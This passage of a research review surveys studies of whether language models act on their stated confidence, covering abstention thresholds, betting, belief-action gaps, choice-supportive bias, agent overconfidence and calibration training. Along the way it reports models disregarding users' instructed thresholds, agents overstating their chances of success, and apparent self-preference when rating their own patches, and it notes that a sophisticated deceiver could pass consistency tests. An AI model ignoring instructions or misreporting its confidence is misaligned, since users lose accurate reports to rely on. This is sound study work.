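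GPT-4o's abstentions also followed its confidence, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities of the answer tokens and recalibrated on separate questions. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. At a confidence of 0.77, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. This threshold can't be judged right or wrong, because the prompt didn't specify a penalty for wrong answers. It would be appropriate if abstaining scored zero and a wrong answer lost about 3.3 times as many points as a correct one earned.

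When the researchers did specify a threshold, GPT-4o responded to it but didn't follow it exactly. If c is its confidence in percent, the instructed threshold at which it was as likely to abstain as to answer was about

T = 1.8c − 97.6

An agent that followed the instruction would have T = c. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o's T is only 46%, so if told to answer when more than 60% confident, it would usually abstain. DeepSeek's model gave its own confidence and the instructed threshold about equal weight. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, gave its confidence too little weight, and its behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

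Kim and Jung (2026), whose work Moon cites, likewise found that an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. Moon also describes earlier experiments in which frontier models chose better when they decided in steps, first answering, then estimating their confidence, then calculating the expected value.

Models' decisions fit their reported confidence better when the penalty for failure is low. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model stated its chance of success before accepting or declining. The researchers chose the tasks so that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. All the models overestimated their chances, but given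 those estimates, their decisions were close to those of an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent would accept any contract with a stated chance of success above 0.5, so a model that reports high confidence and accepts nearly everything will look rational. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly maximised expected utility, given the models' reported confidence, at penalties of 5 or less.

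Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's utility function from its choices, allowing for risk aversion. As its failures accumulated, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, while its stated confidence fell much less. The researchers interpreted this as risk aversion, but the credence behind its decisions may instead have fallen further than the confidence it reported. As with the ice-cream seller, the choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

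### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found a more basic mismatch, with models often betting against the probabilities they had reported. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, to estimate the probability of the events in 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and the market's probability and asked it to bet. If the market's probability is 0.454 and the model's is 0.3, the model should bet on No, however much it stakes. Even the most consistent model bet on the side its reported probability favoured no more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more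 often than not.

The stronger models, GPT-4o and both Gemini models, staked exactly the right amount when they bet on a fair coin toss and the market's odds were wrong. Their bets on real events weren't random either. Pal and colleagues ran the experiment with two different utility functions and reported a correlation of around 85–90% between the directions of a model's bets in the two versions.

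Only the betting prompt showed the market's probability, but this can't easily explain a bet on the wrong side. A forecaster who treats the market as evidence and moves from 0.3 part of the way towards 0.454 still has a credence below the market's, and should still bet on No, only with less money. The betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate first, and a more likely explanation is that this new estimate differed from the old one. In that case, the bet may have matched the model's belief at the time, and the inconsistency was between its earlier and later beliefs. The published betting prompt includes a worked example of a bet on Yes but none of a bet on No, which may also have influenced some bets.

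*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports a similarly weak link in five small games with hidden information, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. Each model chose a move and then, in a separate call, stated its belief about what it couldn't see. In positions where a model's moves responded to the state of the game, the share of moves that were best responses to the stated belief exceeded chance by only 0.19 for a Qwen model and 0.17 for a Mistral model. For OLMo it was 0.04 below chance. Again the prompts differed. The belief prompt included an instruction to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, and the move prompt didn't describe the opponent.

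### Tests that allow any payoffs

Comparing decisions with stated payoffs assumes that the model cares about those payoffs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this assumption. They ask whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its values, could hold the reported belief and act as the model does. Their agent chooses action a with probability q_a, and these probabilities maximise

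Σ q_a · EU(a) − C(q)

The expected utilities come from the reported belief. C is a penalty that can make choices somewhat random or keep them close to a habit. The agent's utilities may depend on its action and the outcome, but not on other details of the case. Without that restriction, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent liked behaving that way.

An agent that acts on the confidence it reports has to pass a sufficiency test, which means that once we know its report, its action should carry no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. Its reports are perfectly calibrated. But suppose it then diagnoses heart disease in 50 of these patients, and 20 of those have it, compared with 10 of the other 50. The model distinguished between patients to whom it had given the same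 probability, so it must have had information that it left out of its reports.

The agent must also pass a monotonicity test, which checks that its choices shift with the probability it reports. Let d_a be the utility of action a if the patient has the disease, minus its utility if the patient doesn't. As the reported probability rises, the average Σ q_a · d_a must not fall. Since nobody knows a model's utilities, the researchers check whether any values of d_a satisfy this condition. They prove that some agent of roughly this kind could have produced the data if and only if the data pass both tests.

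Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, and two simulated sets of young patients with fever or persistent crying. Each task had 200 cases. For each case, the model gave a probability in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, but most failed only slightly. Knowing the action as well as the report reduced the squared error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models. On the monotonicity test, choices clearly shifted with the report in nine combinations. In six others, the data were compatible with a shift too small to confirm. Only Llama's decisions about fever violated monotonicity.

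A model can fail the sufficiency test without holding anything back. If the stated number is the model's credence plus random error, an action that follows the credence will always add information to even a sincere report. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that the model holds the belief, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass them.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for random error by not equating the belief with any single answer. They put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models considered whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Three of the questions asked how likely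 something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. From the answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred one number z for each case, between 0 and 1, and modelled the probability P of acting as

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β · ln(z/(1 − z))

with a separate α and β for each question. If α is 2.2 and β is 1, for example, the model acts half the time when z is 0.1 and more often when z is higher.

They then inferred z for new cases from the probability questions alone and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together, but in weak models it had much less.

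Predictable decisions can still use the wrong threshold, because the fitted α and β can represent any threshold. A model that acted at 40% when its instructions called for 10% would be just as easy to predict. So Smolin and Wilder also compared instructions that describe the same threshold in different ways. A 10% threshold follows from telling a model to act whenever the probability exceeds 10%, telling it to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offering it a bet that wins nine points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the right threshold under all three descriptions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further from it, and the wording affected them more. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was described as a bet.

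A model can also reach different beliefs about the same case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.2 reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. A report and a decision from separate conversations may therefore rest on different beliefs, which could partly explain the results of both Pal and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues.

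### What drives the decision

Even a reliable correlation between confidence and decisions doesn't show that one causes the other. Kumaran and colleagues tested for causation by altering Gemma 3 27B's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 on which it had only a slight preference. They then added this difference, or its opposite, while the model processed new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

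The researchers attribute about 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, and about 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. These shares are hard to interpret because the researchers built the high-confidence and low-confidence sets by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, and both are probabilities of making a choice. The difference they added could therefore partly represent a tendency to answer rather than confidence in the answer. The experiment still shows that something closely connected with confidence drives abstention, which the other studies could only infer from correlations.

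Kumaran and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemma and models from DeepSeek and Qwen to rate their confidence in their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They did this in a separate query, before the models had the option to abstain. In all four models, the ratings helped to predict later abstention even after controlling for token probabilities. But the ratings were worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence therefore reflects part of what leads a model to abstain, including a part that token probabilities miss.

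Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimate a model's belief without relying on what it reports. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, move through a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They trained classifiers to work out from the model's activations where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. These give a probability q(s) for each possible state s. From the model's moves, they also inferred a value V for each state. If T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from s, the belief-action gap for a chosen move a is

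R = max_b Σ q(s) · V(T(s, b)) − Σ q(s) · V(T(s, a))

where both sums run over the states. R is the expected value that the model gives up by not making the best move for its decoded belief.

Suppose the model has a 0.8 credence that it is in the left corridor and 0.2 that it is in the right one. Going up leads to a state worth 1 from the left corridor and 0 from the right, and going down leads to a state worth 0 from the left and 1 from the right. Going up then has an expected value of 0.8, and going down 0.2. If the model goes down, R is 0.6. If it goes up, R is 0, even if it was actually in the right corridor.

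Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap by giving the model more accurate information about its position. In states absent from their training data, the classifiers identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

The size of the fall is less certain because it depends on the inferred values. Before reasoning, these values predicted 29.2% of the model's moves in new states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. The gap before reasoning may look large partly because the researchers had little idea what the model was aiming for.

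Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly about its surroundings, though R doesn't include those reports. They describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. Its reports and its choices mostly changed separately. The researchers recorded 682 changes in which move the model favoured as it reasoned, and only 14 of them coincided with any of its six reports about the current state becoming right or wrong.

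### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they took as the model's belief and in what they assumed about the costs of acting.

| Study | Source of the belief | Costs or values |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Confidence stated with the answer | Penalties in the prompt |
| Pal and colleagues | Token probabilities or a stated probability | Market odds in the prompt |
| Yamin and colleagues | Probability stated in a separate conversation | Any that fit the choices |
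| Smolin and Wilder | Inferred from many answers | Threshold fitted, then compared with instructions |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Token probabilities and a stated rating | Model's own threshold, then an instructed one |
| Okcu and colleagues | Decoded from activations | Inferred from the model's moves |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups treat penalties. Suppose a model reports a different confidence for each question but answers all of them at every penalty. Under Wang and colleagues' measure, it shows a severe mismatch. It wouldn't violate either of Yamin and colleagues' conditions, because an action that never varies carries no information about the outcome and never moves in the wrong direction. An agent that didn't care about penalties would behave this way. So one group could be right that a model ignores stated penalties, while the other is right that the same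 model's reports fit its behaviour.

The results also depend on the task. In most of Smolin and Wilder's questions, such as whether to screen a patient, acting and not acting were both ordinary choices. Abstaining is less ordinary for a model trained extensively to answer questions, and Wang and colleagues asked the model for its best answer. Kumaran and colleagues encouraged caution in their prompt and made abstaining one of five numbered options.

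More capable models generally do better, and Smolin and Wilder's results improve fairly steadily with general ability. But capability can't explain all the variation in results. GPT-4o usually bet against its belief in Pal and colleagues' experiment, but abstained in line with its confidence in Kumaran and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues tested several newer models that hardly abstained.

Measuring confidence differently can even reverse the conclusion about whether a model acts on it. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they stuck to them. A consistent model should stick to its more confident answers more often. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, the rank correlation between confidence and sticking to the answer was 0.64 when confidence was measured as the share of repeated answers that agreed, but −0.89 when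 it was measured from token probabilities.

### Whether a mismatch can be justified

Philosophers have defended several ways of acting that an agent's reported credence doesn't seem to support. The question here is whether any of those defenses applies when a model states a confidence of 0.5 and still answers despite a 100-point penalty for being wrong, for an expected loss of 49.5 points.

Acceptance, in Bratman's sense, wouldn't excuse a model that answers just as readily when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100 as when it is 0.1. Bratman's building owner relied on his assumption about costs only for the decision it suited, while this model takes its answer for granted regardless of what depends on it. An imprecise credence wouldn't excuse the model either. The worst-case rule would make it abstain more often, and the more permissive rules would let it answer at a penalty of 100 only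 if its range of probabilities reached 0.99. If its range were that wide, a report of 0.5 would leave most of the range out.

Answering every question is a mistake when the prompt sets a high penalty for wrong answers, even if the model adopted that policy for good reason before it saw the question. This defence is more promising, because Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so guessing may have been the best policy under the conditions that shaped the model. An updateless agent can also rationally follow a policy that loses in the case at hand, as in counterfactual mugging, but it does so because the same policy gains it more in another case. Here the model gains nothing elsewhere by answering. Since the prompt states the penalty, the model could abstain when the penalty is 100 and still guess when there is none.

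The model might instead give no weight to the points, perhaps because most users want an answer and nobody will actually deduct any. Its choice would then fit its own values, so there would be no mismatch between its reported confidence and its action. It would still be ignoring the user's instructions, which matters when the consequences are real.

Some of the other cases are easier to defend. If Claude Sonnet 3.5 declined contracts because it disliked risk, its reports of a high chance of success could still be sincere. GPT-4o was free to choose a threshold of 77% when nobody had given it one. Abstaining at 80% confidence was harder to justify when the instruction was to answer above 60%, because the user had already decided how much caution was appropriate. A model that gives up an answer when a user objects could be accepting the user's view for the sake of the conversation, as Bratman's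 host does with his friend's innocence. Finding out would require asking for the model's credence again in a different setting. But walking into a wall that the model has just reported serves no purpose described by any of these theories.

The clearest mismatches between reported confidence and action in these experiments are failures, and the defensible ones are mostly cases where the researchers didn't know or didn't specify what the model should value. In a convincing case of principled separation, the model would have to describe its policy in advance, follow it as the stakes changed, and report the same credence to someone who wanted it for another purpose.

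The models Wang and colleagues studied meet part of the last condition, since their stated confidence changes little when the penalty changes. Jeffrey asked the scientist only for an honest credence and left the decision to whoever would face the consequences. A user could treat a model the same way, by collecting its stated confidence and applying the threshold outside the model. This would work reasonably well for GPT-5-mini on GPQA Diamond, but badly for Qwen3-Next Thinking on HLE, where the model stated an average confidence of 0.94 and got fewer than one answer in five right.

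## Whether reported confidence reflects commitment more than correctness

A user who applies the threshold rule to a model's stated confidence needs it to track whether the answer is correct, but it may instead track how committed the model is to the answer. People often favour an option more once they have chosen it. If models do too, answering raises their stated confidence, and separating the report from the answer could remove that error. If the model is already overconfident before it chooses an answer, separating the two will help less.

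### What the ratings predict

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) adapted an experiment on rodents. The rodent smells a mixture of two odours, goes left or right depending on which is stronger, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Its willingness to wait indicates how sure it was. A language model can also state its confidence, so Kumaran could compare its stated confidence with its later choice.

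The model first answers a question. In a separate query, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either on a ten-step scale or from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. In a third query, the model sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating, and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, and another for separating the answers the model later gave to the user from those it withheld. The decision–truth gap is the difference between them:

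Δ = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

The table gives both AUROCs for four models that answered short factual questions without reasoning first. It compares their ten-step ratings with recalibrated token probabilities.

| Model | Rating, correctness | Rating, abstention | Tokens, correctness | Tokens, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
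| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Gemma 4's ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but they predicted well which answers it would withhold. Across these factual questions and a harder set on science and technology, the gap (how much better a measure predicted withholding than correctness) ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 for the ten-step ratings, from −0.05 to 0.25 for the 0–100 ratings, and from −0.06 to 0.14 for token probabilities. The average gap for token probabilities was close to zero, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o did show one on the factual questions.

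The abstention prompt included a warning to be cautious, as in the earlier study of GPT-4o's abstentions. Without that warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its factual answers instead of 72%, but the overall pattern remained. Four models that reasoned before answering also showed this pattern. The gap in their ratings was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16.

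A gap like this doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the ratings. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, half with a credence of 0.6 and half with a credence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, so 30 of the answers at 0.6 are right and 40 of those at 0.8 are. It reports its credences honestly and withholds every answer below 0.7. Its reports predict its decisions perfectly, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because many of the answers at 0.6 are right and some of those at 0.8 are wrong. The resulting gap of 0.38 is larger than any in the table, even though the agent is calibrated and honest.

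### Whether abstention is only a threshold on a noisy estimate

Kumaran recognises this problem and considers a rival account, on which a rating is a noisy estimate of the truth and the model abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold. To test it, he removed from each rating the part that token probabilities could predict. He fitted a line

rating = a + b · (token confidence) + residual

and checked what the residuals still predicted. If the line gives a rating of 0.75 for answers with a token confidence of 0.8, an actual rating of 0.85 leaves a residual of +0.10.

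This works only if token confidence captures most of the evidence about correctness that the ratings contain, as it does in the models that didn't reason first. When Kumaran predicted correctness from all three measures together, token confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, while each kind of rating typically added about 2%.

After Kumaran removed from the ten-step ratings whatever token confidence could predict, the residuals still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). When he instead removed from token confidence whatever the ratings could predict, the residuals still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). He concludes that ratings contain a component tied to commitment and independent of the truth. He argues that if the rival account were right, the ratings' residuals would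 be measurement noise and would predict neither outcome.

But this follows only if the noise doesn't affect the decision. On the rival account it does, because the model applies its threshold to the noisy estimate. Suppose two answers both have a token confidence of 0.8 and are equally likely to be right. The model overestimates one at 0.85 and underestimates the other at 0.65. With a threshold of 0.75, it gives the user the first answer and withholds the second. The residuals, +0.10 and −0.10, then predict its decisions perfectly but carry no information about correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

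The model's input doesn't include its rating when it decides, so the same error would have to arise in both queries. That could easily happen, because an answer that looks familiar for some irrelevant reason will probably look familiar both times.

The residuals can't just be random error that is new in each query, because such error wouldn't predict the later decision. They also don't seem to be extra evidence about correctness that token probabilities miss, since in several combinations answers with lower residuals were slightly more likely to be right. This second conclusion is weaker for the models that reasoned first, because their ratings often distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their token probabilities did.

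The remaining factor affects both the rating and the decision but has little to do with correctness. Kumaran calls it readiness to commit. It could equally be a mistaken credence that the model sincerely reports and then acts on. In that case, the model's actions would match its report, and producing the report separately would not correct the mistake.

Kumaran also trained classifiers on Gemma 4's activations just after it answered, before it had seen the abstention prompt. They predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, and Kumaran infers that the signal for abstention emerges largely after the model has answered. But the model hadn't read the answer options by the end of the question, so reading them may account for some of the increase. He also found that pushing the activations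 in a direction specific to the ratings changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. This adds to the evidence from Kumaran and colleagues that confidence helps drive abstention.

None of these results shows that answering makes a model more confident, since lowering every rating by 0.2 would leave the AUROCs unchanged. Testing whether a choice raises confidence requires varying whether the model has access to that choice.

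### Seeing one's own answer

In psychology, *choice-supportive bias* is the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. Researchers can't make a person forget an answer on demand, but they can delete a model's answer from the text it receives, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did with Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

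The model had to pick the correct latitude for a city from two options. In a second turn, it saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model then gave a final answer. The researchers measured its confidence from recalibrated token probabilities.

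Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised its confidence in that option by about 0.21. The clearest comparison comes from the trials with blank advice, where the model received no new information about the city. In those trials, its average confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden but too high by 0.21 when that answer was visible, and it never changed a visible answer.

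The other models that the researchers could test in this way showed the same bias. Showing the model its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.20 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.14 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose token probabilities were unavailable, changed its answer 42.6% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) also found, in experiments with up to 19 models, that agents may judge or remember options in ways that support their earlier choices.

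To check whether Gemma was just copying the answer in front of it, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so its responses still depended on the question.

They also repeated the latitude experiment but told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. An ideal reasoner would, if anything, give more weight to another model's answer than to its own, because another model's answer might be new evidence, while its own adds nothing to the probabilities that produced it.

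This is good evidence that having chosen an answer makes a model more likely to choose it again. It is less direct evidence about reports, because the researchers didn't ask the model to state its confidence. They measured the probability that its final answer would be a particular option, and a tendency to be consistent could raise that probability even if the model wouldn't have rated the answer any higher.

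The result suggests asking for confidence in a separate query that doesn't attribute the answer to the model. In Kumaran's later experiment, the models rated their answers in a separate query, but the prompt still described each one as "your previous answer". If stated confidence has the same bias as token probabilities, a separate query won't remove it while the prompt still attributes the answer to the model. Kumaran didn't vary the attribution, so we can't tell from his ratings whether stated confidence has this bias.

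Hiding the answer has a cost when the model is also hearing objections. Suppose it has a confidence of 0.8 in its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence after opposing advice by an average of about 2.6 times the correct amount, which would leave it at about 0.37 in this example. Supporting advice moved its confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount. Its confidence after opposing advice therefore averaged 0.30 too low with the answer hidden, but 0.09 too high with it visible. The two biases partly cancelled out, so removing only one made the confidence less accurate. GPT-4o was so sensitive to opposing advice that its confidence was 0.25 too low even with its answer visible.

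### Agents that predict their own success

An agent that spends many steps on a task has more opportunity to become committed to its approach than a model choosing between two latitudes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for forecasts at several stages of a long task. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires substantial changes to software.

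For each task, separate agents running on the same model estimated the probability of success. One read the task and the existing code before any work began. Others judged the unfinished work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Another reviewed the finished patch, and one more was told to look for bugs in it before giving its estimate. None could see the test results.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before work | Estimate from patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
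|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were far too high before any work had begun. Seeing the finished patch changed them by only about three points for GPT and Claude, and lowered Gemini's by 22 points. Commitment to completed work therefore can't be the main cause of this overconfidence. The reviewers were overconfident even though they hadn't written the patches, so a separate context did not prevent it. Kaddour and colleagues didn't ask the agents that did the work for their own estimates, which might have been higher still.

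Kaddour and colleagues used 25 tasks to test whether models favour their own patches. GPT gave its own patches an average estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%, a significant difference that they interpret as self-preference. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%, which they interpret as the opposite. A simpler explanation is that GPT's patches were better, since both reviewers rated them about 20 points higher than Gemini's and GPT solved more of the 100 tasks.

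Estimates made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates based on the finished patch, but none of the differences was significant. The AUROCs before and after the work were 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first agent gave a 45% chance of success because the correct internal name for the setting would be hard to find. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. If this happens often, showing the reviewer more of the work could make its reported confidence less accurate, even when the work isn't its own.

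Between the first and last checkpoints of the work, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended up underconfident. Growing commitment would have raised confidence instead. The size of the fall didn't help identify failures. It had no significant relationship with the outcome for GPT or Gemini. For Claude, the relationship was weak but significant, and confidence fell more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

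Looking for bugs gave the best calibration of the main methods for all three models. Compared with ordinary review, it reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being correct to a one-line patch that failed. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the patch 25%.

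Such discoveries don't explain GPT's improvement, however. Looking for bugs lowered its estimates by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, so it became more pessimistic about both. Recalibrating its ordinary estimates worked much better, with an error of 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops for failures would make their estimates more informative, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

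### Overconfidence on hard tasks

The difficulty of these tasks may explain much of the overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This would happen if models were poor at judging how hard a task is. An agent that always reported 0.7 would be overconfident by 0.48 on tasks it solved 22% of the time and underconfident by 0.2 on tasks it solved 90% of the time, without being committed to anything.

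In Kumaran's data, calibration varied greatly with question difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence ratings had a calibration error of 0.01 on a set of questions where it was right 94% of the time, but 0.48 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right 32% of the time.

Misjudged difficulty fits the coding results better than commitment does, because it predicts that estimates will be too high before the work starts. It can't explain why Gemma 3 12B became more confident when it saw its own answer, since the questions were equally hard in both conditions. A developer can try to prevent that increase in confidence by asking for the report in a new context and not telling the model that the answer is its own. But to know how often attempts like this one succeed, the model would still have to learn from the results of earlier attempts, for example by training on them.

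## Whether training the report separately reduces overconfidence

A model can learn how often its attempts succeed if its training rewards accurate reports. Most reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming rewards only correct answers, so the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward. Since 2025, researchers have tried either adding a score for the confidence to the answer's reward or rewarding the confidence separately.

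### Rewarding only correct answers

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 contest, the model's average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

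This is expected. If a model gives the right answer to a question in 60% of its responses, its average reward keeps rising as that answer becomes more probable, until it gives that answer every time. It then also gives one answer almost every time on new questions, even if that answer is wrong.

It is harder to say how much overconfidence grew. For token probabilities, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a measure that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248. By the paper's definitions, the first measure can't exceed the second, so the researchers must have calculated them on different bases.

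The ECE of stated confidence also fell, from 0.435 to 0.372, because accuracy rose by 11 points while average stated confidence rose by only about 5, as inferred from these figures. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so the stated numbers were almost no use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a clearer increase in overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA, which asks questions about supplied texts. When rewarded only for correctness, the model got 63% right on HotpotQA. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it always stated a confidence of 1. On six other datasets, this training hardly changed its accuracy (53.3% before and 53.9% after), but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Damani explains in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI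 models to say “I’m not sure”* that this kind of training gives a model no incentive to express uncertainty, so it learns to guess.

### One reward for the whole response

Damani and colleagues call their remedy reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence q. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the whole response earns

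R = a − (q − a)²

This reward combines correctness with the Brier score, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments. If a model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p².

On HotpotQA, training with RLCR gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 and accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for training on correctness alone. For models trained on mathematics and tested on three mathematics datasets, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10 and accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9% for correctness alone. The calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. On the six other datasets, the HotpotQA model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, which is less than half the error of correctness-only training but still large.

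RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty, so the researchers tested each change alone. Adding the analysis to the correctness-only model reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

### Two rewards for two parts of the response

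Ma and colleagues keep the rewards apart in a method they call Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). It works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence. The trainer samples eight such responses to each question.
2. Each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer also calculates g, the share of the eight answers that are right.
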